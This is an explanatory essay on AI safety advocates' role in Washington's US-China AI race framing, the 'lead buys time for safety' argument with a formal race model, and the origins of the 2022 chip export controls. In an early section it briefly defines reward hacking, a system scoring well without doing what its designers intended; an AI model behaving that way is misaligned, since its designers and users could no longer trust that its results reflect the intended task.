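# AI safety advocates and the idea of an AI race with China in Washington

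## Who the safety advocates are and what the race framing claims

AI safety advocates are people and organisations whose stated main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. From about 2019 they established a presence in Washington through think tanks, government posts, paid fellowships, testimony to Congress and widely read essays. Over roughly the same period, Washington began to describe AI as a race with China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. By September 2026 President Donald Trump was declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026)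 cites both as signs that the race story has taken hold.

Safety advocates have argued both for and against the race framing, and some have done both. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2017 that a US-China race could create a "perfect storm" for safety catastrophes. Eight years later he firmly advocated beating China to AGI, as Paul Triolo, a critic of American chip policy, points out in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

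### Who counts as a safety advocate

The field of AI safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed AGI as a threat to human survival, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as its first author, then translated the concern into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most beneficial uses of money and careers, supplied much of the young field's money and talent. The two are still hard to separate, since many of the field's biggest names speak at effective altruist conferences and share the movement's donors, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

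The field's boundaries are much less clear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what belongs to it. On the simplest account, anyone who tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI works on AI safety, including people who study biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation. In practice, researchers and organisations often reserve the label for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think this is a mistake, and they may be right about how the discipline should define itself. But the narrow usage is more useful for a history of the race with China, because the argument about the race depends on what far more capable systems might do.

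The AI companies are the hardest to classify. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI, and former OpenAI executives founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its mission. Both now build frontier models, the most capable systems of their time. Transformer cites Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, who said that if people who feared climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong. In March 2026 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand an end to the AI race, so at least some safety advocates regard the company as part of the problem.

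But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the company among the safety advocates. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes of "many safety advocates (including Anthropic)" and lists what they have asked for so far: transparency laws, data on AI's effects on jobs, and export controls on chips. Anton Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, places the company to the right of safety organisations and to the left of the rest of the industry. He also thinks its roles conflict, because people will discount a laboratory's warnings about danger if it also lobbies for particular laws.

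Safety advocates look far more responsible for the idea of a contest that democracies must win if Anthropic counts as one of them, because Amodei, its chief executive, has done as much as anyone in these circles to promote that idea. Anthropic also has a commercial stake that a charity lacks, because a rule that slows Chinese developers helps their American competitors, whatever the motive behind it.

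### The main organisations

Six bodies recur throughout this history.

- Open Philanthropy is the largest funder of AI safety work, financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took the name Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025, by which time it had directed more than $4 billion to causes of all kinds.
- The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a Georgetown University think tank that began in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.
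- RAND is a much older research organisation with long ties to the US military, and a recipient of Open Philanthropy money.
- The Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years, according to the notice for the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Open Philanthropy has funded this programme too.
- Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.
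- The Future of Life Institute is an American nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter, which asked laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months.

Only some of these are safety organisations in the strict sense. RAND studies subjects ranging from health insurance to nuclear strategy, and CSET's stated purpose is nonpartisan technical analysis. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* includes the Horizon Institute's defence that its fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". A grant from a safety funder shows a connection, but it doesn't show that all the recipient's staff share the funder's beliefs, let alone that the funder dictated a conclusion.

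### Four claims in one story

"Race framing" means describing AI as a contest between the United States and China that one side must win or lead. People usually present it as a single idea, but it contains four:

- China is a close competitor in AI.
- AGI is near.
- Whoever gets AGI first will gain lasting dominance.
- The United States must therefore lead.

These claims are mostly independent of one another, and people in this debate accept quite different combinations of them.

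The claim that China is close can refer to what Chinese companies can build or to what the Chinese government is trying to do. Estimates of what the companies can build depend on what one measures. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's real edge is having about nine times as much AI computing power, and that a lead of a few months in research matters much less. As for the government's aims, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and that China's top economic planners compare AI to electricity and the steam engine. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which makes its criticism of ideas popular among the foundation's grantees a little more striking.) The chief executives of some Chinese companies, including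 DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, though with a fraction of the money. China could therefore be a strong competitor in AI without being in the race to AGI that Washington has in mind.

Predictions of when AGI will arrive are about technology, not China as such. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Predicted timelines have shortened quickly since then. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it has already arrived.

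The claim about lasting dominance needs the longest chain of reasoning. In the scenario described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), AI systems eventually become able to do most AI research. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, because better systems do better research, and a small lead grows until nobody can close it. The leader uses its AI to develop cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation, missile defences that cancel out its nuclear deterrent, and huge swarms of drones. It can then disarm its rivals at little expense and little risk to itself, a position usually called a decisive strategic advantage.

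Each step in that argument has its doubters. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any advantage before it can become permanent. The argument's proponents also assume, though they often don't stress it, that the winner can control what it has built. Amadori and colleagues describe a rival "extinction doctrine" whose adherents agree that AI will advance very fast and become overwhelmingly powerful, but expect humans to lose control of it, in which case the first country to build superintelligence would win nothing.

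Rendall and his co-authors take near-term AGI seriously but still oppose racing. They argue that the United States might lose, that fear of a sudden shift in power could start a war, and that haste makes a loss of human control more likely. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he sees no demonstration that a better model leads to military domination, which also depends heavily on factories, energy, minerals and alliances.

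Some members of the Trump administration hold almost the reverse combination. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", while David Sacks, as the White House's lead on AI, said that winning meant a world running on American technology. They want America to lead, but for different reasons, and two officials who both say "we must win" can have quite different goals. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* makes the same distinction, between military supremacy, which resembles a race for nuclear weapons, and economic supremacy, which is more like a race to secure oil.

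### Holding China back and speeding America up

Two policies follow from the race framing, and people can support one without the other. One is to hold China back by denying it what it needs to build advanced AI. The other is to speed America up, with more data centres and power stations, more money for research, more military purchasing and, in many versions, fewer rules. Senator Ted Cruz argued for fewer rules in 2025, saying that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats his remark as typical of how American politicians use the race.

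Which policy looks sensible depends on which of the four claims one believes. If AGI is near and the first to build it dominates, even a short delay to China's programme could be very valuable, and the cost to chip companies looks small by comparison. If AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, market share matters more, and selling American chips abroad can look like a way to win. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has made this argument against export controls. Transformer notes that Sacks agreed, reasoning that it is better for Chinese systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own.

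A single proposal can also include policies that pull in opposite directions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which their models improve, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He also asked Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling. Together, these measures would slow America somewhat while holding China back a good deal. Beijing criticized the plan, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

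### Why chips became the lever

An AI chip is a processor that carries out enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for computer graphics. Developers link thousands of them to train a model, and then need more to run it for users. An export control bars companies from selling listed goods to certain countries or buyers, or requires them to get a government licence first. The US Commerce Department administers these rules for AI chips, and they can cover goods that foreign companies make with American technology.

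Chips are the easiest input to withhold from an AI developer. Ideas spread through papers and conversation, researchers change jobs, and anyone with access to software can copy it, but an advanced chip is a physical object that very few companies know how to make. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the best ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, relying on machines from a handful of American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. Chips also seemed to matter most. Models had improved for years as developers trained them with more compute, meaning chips and the processing power they supply, and in a policy paper Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. In The Cairo Review, Triolo writes that the idea of compute as a chokepoint came from safety researchers who wanted to prevent the misuse of AI in general. By his account, their focus narrowed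 to China in 2021 and 2022, shortly before the Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022.

All of this assumes that more compute will keep producing better AI and that nobody will find a way to build it with less. Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite them.

### What would count as caution

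Most safety advocates say they want more caution, which can mean at least four things. The first is testing. Amodei now proposes compulsory outside tests of the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government power to block a model that fails. The second is broader regulation, such as the California and New York laws that require developers to disclose their safety practices. The third is slower development, either through a pause like the one the Future of Life Institute asked for or through the milder pacing Amodei describes. The fourth is agreement with rivals, above all China, on limits that both sides would keep.

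These do not always go together. A company can welcome tests but refuse to pause, and a government can regulate its own developers strictly while refusing to talk to Beijing. The wish to be cautious also conflicts with the wish to stay ahead, often in the same person. Semafor summarised a January 2026 essay by Amodei as saying that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

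When Open Philanthropy explained its founding grant to CSET in 2019, it wrote that many people in national security were too focused on technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much worse. It hoped that better advice would make policymakers more careful. Former CSET staff later helped drive the chip controls from inside the Biden administration.

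It is hard to tell whether what safety advocates said and did about China changed American policy, and whether it made the country more or less cautious about AI. Industry executives and defence officials had talked about an AI race since 2017 and might have won many of the same policies without the advocates' help. The effect on caution is hard to judge because a single chip rule could slow Chinese developers, give American developers room to test their models, and make Beijing less willing to negotiate.

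## The argument that a lead over China buys time for safety

Safety advocates who support chip controls often argue that building advanced AI safely takes extra time, which a developer with a rival close behind can't spare. If the United States is well ahead of China, they argue, American developers can slow down when their systems become dangerous, test them, fix the problems they find and still finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would make this possible, and Amodei's proposal to slow American laboratories while keeping chips from China relies on much the same idea.

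As a case for chip controls, the argument has five premises:

1. Developers in a close race cut back on safety.
2. A larger lead relieves that pressure.
3. The leader will spend the time it gains on safety.
4. Denying China chips makes the American lead larger.
5. China's reaction does not cancel the gain.

Few people in this debate dispute that close races are dangerous. There is far more disagreement about what the leader would do with its extra time and how China would respond.

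### Close races and the price of safety

Rendall and colleagues argue that it is quicker and easier to build AGI without regard for safety than to build it safely, so the least careful competitor has an advantage. A race also draws time and money away from safety research, and it encourages secrecy, which makes the risks harder to debate in public. Fear of losing could make even careful officials reckless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

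The less safety costs, the less a developer gains by cutting it, and the cost may be small. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander looked at the laws that safety advocates were proposing in 2025, which would make the biggest companies publish safety policies, not retaliate against whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. He guessed that the testing would cost a company like OpenAI about $25 million, against $25 billion to $75 billion to train GPT-6. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would push the true cost nearer to 1% of training, and he allowed perhaps another 1% for later demands such as outside audits. At a total of about 2%, a country that could otherwise train a model ten times bigger than China's best could still train one about 9.8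 times bigger.

Alexander's estimate is a persuasive answer to people who oppose safety rules because of China. But it also weakens the argument that America needs a bigger lead before it can take safety precautions. If precautions cost 2%, the existing lead covers them many times over. A larger lead matters only if safety requires much more, such as stopping for a year to work out how to control a system more capable than its developers. Alexander's figures don't cover that case, since he estimates only the cost of tests and paperwork. He notes that most people who want a full pause want China to pause too.

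### A model of the race

Safety researchers modeled AI races mathematically well before Washington took up the subject. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

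Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d, and suppose the leader chooses safety s.

- To overtake, the follower must make up the whole gap by taking risks, so it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI then works with a probability of about s − d, and that is also what the gamble is worth to it.
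- If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that outcome at 1 − e. Staying behind is therefore worth s(1 − e).

The follower stays behind as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake, so it chooses s = d/e, or complete safety if d is at least e. When d is smaller than e, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, writing the gap as Δ.

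The formula supports the idea that a lead buys safety, but only while enmity stays the same. Suppose chip controls widen the lead and also make the two sides more hostile:

| Situation | Lead (d) | Enmity (e) | Winner's safety (d/e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Wider lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Wider lead, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |

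These numbers are invented, because nobody knows how to measure the enmity between two governments on a scale from 0 to 1. They illustrate that a policy lowers the risk only if it raises the lead by a larger percentage than it raises enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the policy would no longer lower the risk if enmity also grew by half, to 0.6.

Two other results from Armstrong and colleagues' model bear on the contest with China. The first is that more teams generally mean more danger when everyone's capabilities are public, because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are drawn at random from a fixed range, the average gap between the top two is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. The second is that the risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This finding is uncomfortable for people who want rivals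 to inspect each other's projects, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

The model is simplified, and some of its omissions matter a great deal here. The leader's safety depends on its gap to whichever team is second, and the closest competitor of a leading American laboratory is usually another American laboratory. Chip controls on China don't widen that gap. A defender of the controls can reply that Washington can regulate American companies but not Chinese ones, so a comfortable lead over China removes the main excuse for not regulating American companies. That seems partly right, but the benefit then depends on Washington actually writing the rules.

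The model also leaves out changes over time. Teams choose their safety levels once, whereas a real lead shrinks as the leader takes time for safety work, and theft could erase it overnight. Enmity is fixed, the same for every team, and never above 1, so the model excludes the "Better dead than Red" attitude, in which a team prefers disaster to a rival's victory. A losing team can only take more risks or accept defeat. It can't attack the leader, steal its work or offer a treaty.

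### Whether the leader would use the time

In the model, the leader always takes as much safety as its lead allows. Real governments and companies might prefer to stay further ahead.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses an example to explain why states race, but the same example shows how a lead could change a government's mind. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and considers that outcome as bad as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares above all about its own survival will go ahead. But if chip controls reduced China's chance to 5%, the same government would do better to wait.

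There is some evidence that companies will slow down while they are ahead. In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed. But a chief executive's commitment is much weaker than a law, and competition gives each company a reason to back out.

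The American government's record is less encouraging. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it will pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would do what people want. In early 2025 its cost-cutting drive targeted all federal employees still on probation, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety. A president whose goal is the lead itself has no obvious reason to give up any of it to make AI safer.

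Even a cautious president would have trouble knowing how large the American lead was. AI capabilities are harder to measure than stocks of planes and missiles, and Rendall and his co-authors describe existing assessments as imprecise and often wrong. A government that can't tell whether it is three months or a year ahead will hesitate to give up three months of its lead for safety.

### How much of a lead chips can provide

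The case that chip controls enlarge the lead is fairly strong, at least for the next few years. In 2025 Alexander equated America's roughly tenfold advantage in computing power to a lead of one to two years. He also cited projections for 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. America would add 31 times as much computing power as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. A 1% or 2% cost for safety rules is tiny by comparison, and Alexander thinks that people who oppose the rules because of China should worry about chip sales instead.

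A common objection is that scarcity forces Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Alexander replies that researchers in both countries are already trying as hard as they can to improve efficiency, and that Chinese models use computing power no more efficiently than American ones. He adds that people who think scarcity helps China never seem to recommend it for America.

It is harder to say how long the advantage will last. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s. Rendall and colleagues think that, in the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Spies could end the advantage sooner by stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief doesn't need to repeat the training. So chip controls probably preserve the advantage for a limited period, and they help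 safety only if the dangerous systems arrive during it.

### What China might do

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind the race and use them to argue against it. If superintelligence would let its first owner overpower a nuclear-armed rival, and governments know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It might attack data centres or chip factories before America could finish, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. Or it might steal the results, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. Theft would erase the American lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

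Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not realise what was at stake, but then America would have no race to win. America might hide its progress, but rivals could probably spot a project of this size from its buildings, supply chains and electricity use. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but that would require a very close race with nearly all resources going into speed, which would leave no room for the safety buffer that was supposed to justify the lead.

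This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a lead big enough to dominate. It is less damaging to the case for a modest lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the older American aim of staying generally ahead in technology. A government that used a lead of a year or so to slow down would give China less cause for panic. But chip controls look much the same to Chinese leaders whether the United States wants time for testing or permanent superiority.

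Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to interfere, but they hope the threat of interference will deter countries from making a bid for superintelligence. Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a country that tried would face covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and perhaps strikes on its data centres. They still want tight controls on AI chips, largely to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, a reason that doesn't depend on America using a lead well. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

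Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a large programme, and it's hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI improving explosively. Two of Rendall's co-authors, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, object in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that deterrence by sabotage could lead to military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

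The best reason to think China's reaction will be mild is that its leaders don't seem to expect superintelligence. Alexander argues that if they did, they wouldn't be so relaxed about being a year or two behind. He describes China's strategy as following closely on models while moving faster to put AI into factories, robots and drones. But a visible American sprint could change their minds.

### Restraint and common ground

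Katzke and Futerman believe the two governments could avoid the race because each would prefer mutual restraint to winning alone. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Neither side has a reason to race unless it expects the other to, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. With these scores, each side should hold back as long as it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

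But changing one number reverses the conclusion. If a government is confident that it can control superintelligence, and values winning alone at 12, racing becomes its best choice whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back is unreliable without enforcement. Much of the disagreement over racing is therefore about how dangerous victory would be. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) leaves this question open and offers policymakers a neutral model, in which the decision to accelerate depends on how they weigh the perceived benefits of being first against risks such as war and loss of control.

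RAND researchers have since looked for aims that both camps could accept. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that humanity needs two things that depend on each other: a way of living alongside AI in which people keep meaningful control over their future, and a global security system stable enough for anyone to build it. Yuan Luming (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the report for a centre at Fudan University, singled out its claim that both countries have an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". This shared interest is a weak basis for a treaty and doesn't settle how large a lead America should seek. It does imply a limit on that lead, since one that left China fearing for its independence would destroy the stability that both sides need.

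Another RAND proposal does not depend on a lead over China. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict the pace of progress. These preparations would be useful whether the United States was ahead of China or behind.

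## From think tank papers to the 2022 chip export controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to anyone in China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Several officials who designed the rules had come from CSET, the Georgetown think tank, where they had published proposals for chip controls. The rules on AI chips went well beyond those proposals. People in Washington with no connection to AI safety had also been pressing for tougher limits.

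### The founding of CSET

Open Philanthropy made its founding grant to CSET in 2019 largely because of its confidence in Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. It added that he broadly shared its interest in cost-effective ways of doing as much good as possible, which is close to a definition of effective altruism. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy. Most of the other founding staff had more conventional backgrounds. William Hannas had been the CIA's main open-source analyst of Chinese science and technology, and Ben Buchanan was a Georgetown academic who had written a book on cybersecurity and international relations.

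CSET planned from the start to prepare people for "key roles within the policy community", so when its staff later moved into the White House, that was the sort of result its funder, Open Philanthropy, had paid for. The funder also worried that drawing attention to AI as a security issue might lead to premature regulation, and it said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $38.9 million that August.

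### What the papers recommended

CSET's early work on export controls was mostly about which ones would fail. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Carrick Flynn, who had come from Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that limits on general AI software and algorithms would be useless because companies and researchers publish most of this work openly. He said such limits would also drive talent away from American firms, and that limits on AI chips would backfire unless Washington first restricted exports of the machines that make them.

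His example was a Chinese supercomputer, the Sunway TaihuLight. When American rules stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones instead. The machine was the world's fastest for two years, and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel might have earned went to Chinese chip designers.

Chipmaking machines were a better target because so few companies can build them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme ultraviolet photolithography machines, which print circuits with light and are needed to mass-produce the newest generation of chips. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (2020), Saif Khan and Flynn calculated that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market in chipmaking equipment, against about 2% for China. They estimated that if the three countries withheld this equipment,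 China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2% to 10.6%, or from 3% to 0.2% when adjusted for the quality of the chips.

Khan and Flynn wanted China to keep buying chips from democracies, which could then refuse to sell to particular customers, such as the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. If China could make all the chips it needed, the democracies would lose that leverage. Khan and Flynn cited weapons, surveillance and human rights as their reasons, and did not mention AGI or the danger of losing control of AI.

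Khan gave more detail in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, published in January 2021, the month of Biden's inauguration. He recommended that the United States and its allies refuse nearly all licences for advanced chipmaking tools but "broadly permit" sales of chips for peaceful commercial use. He warned that cutting off civilian buyers could severely and irreparably harm American chip companies. Private Chinese buyers were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on American and allied chips, while the Chinese state was subsidising its own chip industry by about $15 billion a year, so the trade helped keep the United States and its allies ahead. He also wanted Washington to use export controls only against risks to security and human rights, never for purely economic ends.

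AI safety reasoning appears in Khan's paper in a box labeled as a proposal for AI governance. He suggested that governments track who buys the chips needed to train the most advanced AI systems. They could then restrict anyone found "developing or deploying AI unsafely or unethically" in ways that might set off a race to the bottom on safety. The box is the clearest link between the safety literature and the chip controls, and it takes up half a page in a paper of more than 60 pages.

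In 2020 Buchanan made the more general argument that computing power mattered more to AI than data did. This went against the popular view that China's huge stores of data gave it a natural advantage. If he was right, chips put America in a much stronger position than many officials feared.

### The AI commission and the Trump precedents

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence also made these proposals. Congress had created it in 2018, with Eric Schmidt as its chairman and Matheny among its members. The lawyer Hdeel Abdelhady quotes one of its reports as calling for "unilateral and multilateral export controls" to protect American and allied advantages in AI hardware, especially chipmaking equipment. Its final report, published in 2021 and about 750 pages long, repeated the call for controls and said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China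 in chips. Gregory Allen, an AI policy specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential outside institutions on the subject.

Both built on what the first Trump administration had done. In 2019 it put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The measure did little, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside America were not American exports. So in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, to stop TSMC in Taiwan from making chips for Huawei. The administration also pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and it blacklisted SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

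Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, recalled that he and his colleagues saw a chokepoint in the chip supply chain and that the Trump administration had shown them the legal tools to exploit it. Political Wire's *Biden Reverses Decades of Chinese Trade Policy* (2022) quotes a Politico account that also describes the Biden measures as the result of years of debate across three administrations.

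### Into the White House

By 2021 Matheny, Buchanan, Khan and McGuire had all joined the administration, as had Tarun Chhabra, a China specialist who had worked at CSET and the Brookings Institution. They were spread across the National Security Council and the White House science office. According to The Wire China, they were instructed during the Biden transition to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. With the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, they extended the plan to AI chips and to foreign companies that might otherwise replace American suppliers. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the plan who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to support it.

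Biden told his staff to "use a scalpel" and keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly.

The Commerce Department was the most reluctant agency, and its disagreement with the others became public in late 2021, over SMIC. The Trump administration's order had told officials to refuse licences for tools "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometres or smaller. As Khan had pointed out, almost all of those tools could also make older chips, so the strict standard rarely applied. The Pentagon proposed closing this gap, and Fortune (2021) reported that deputies from four departments would consider replacing "uniquely required" with "capable for use". Commerce's leaders opposed some of the tougher plans because they expected harm to American companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Tech Wire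 Asia (2021). In January 2022 a group of senators asked Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, in a letter whether she supported tighter limits. The friction continued after the new rules were issued, and in October 2023 two senior House Republicans, McCaul and Gallagher (2023), complained to Sullivan that Commerce was not following White House policy.

In the fight over SMIC, the Pentagon and members of Congress wanted stricter controls than Commerce would impose, citing concern about the Chinese military. This bears on how much influence officials from CSET had, because they were pushing in a direction that powerful people already favoured.

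Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, but talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. The White House became less willing to wait because Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Then in August Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response but that the exercises made the need for speed clearer. That month the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its two best chips to China. Sullivan explained the wider policy in a speech on 16 September, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America had to keep "as large of a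 lead as possible".

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The new rules covered four links in the supply chain, which CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes in detail:

- **AI chips.** Sellers needed a licence for any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Officials would refuse nearly every application, so in practice this was a ban.
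- **Chip design.** Chinese companies could no longer have advanced AI chips made abroad, because every advanced factory in the world depends on American equipment and American design software.
- **Chipmaking tools.** American companies could no longer supply equipment for making processors of about 16 nanometres or smaller, or for advanced memory chips. SMIC's most advanced production line faced even tighter limits, which also covered older equipment.
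- **Parts for those tools.** The rules restricted American components that China would need to build chipmaking machines of its own.

Khan helped design these controls, so his paper of January 2021 is a good test of how closely they followed CSET's advice.

| Measure | Khan's advice in January 2021 | The rules of October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking tools | Refuse licences, together with allies | Refuse licences, with America acting alone at first |
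| Advanced AI chips | Sell to civilian buyers; refuse the state, the military and human-rights abusers | Refuse every buyer in China |
| Foreign-made chips | Use American jurisdiction narrowly, and only if allies won't cooperate | Apply it to all advanced AI chips bound for China |
| Chip design software | Keep limits on Chinese designers in reserve | Use their reliance on it immediately, to block production abroad |

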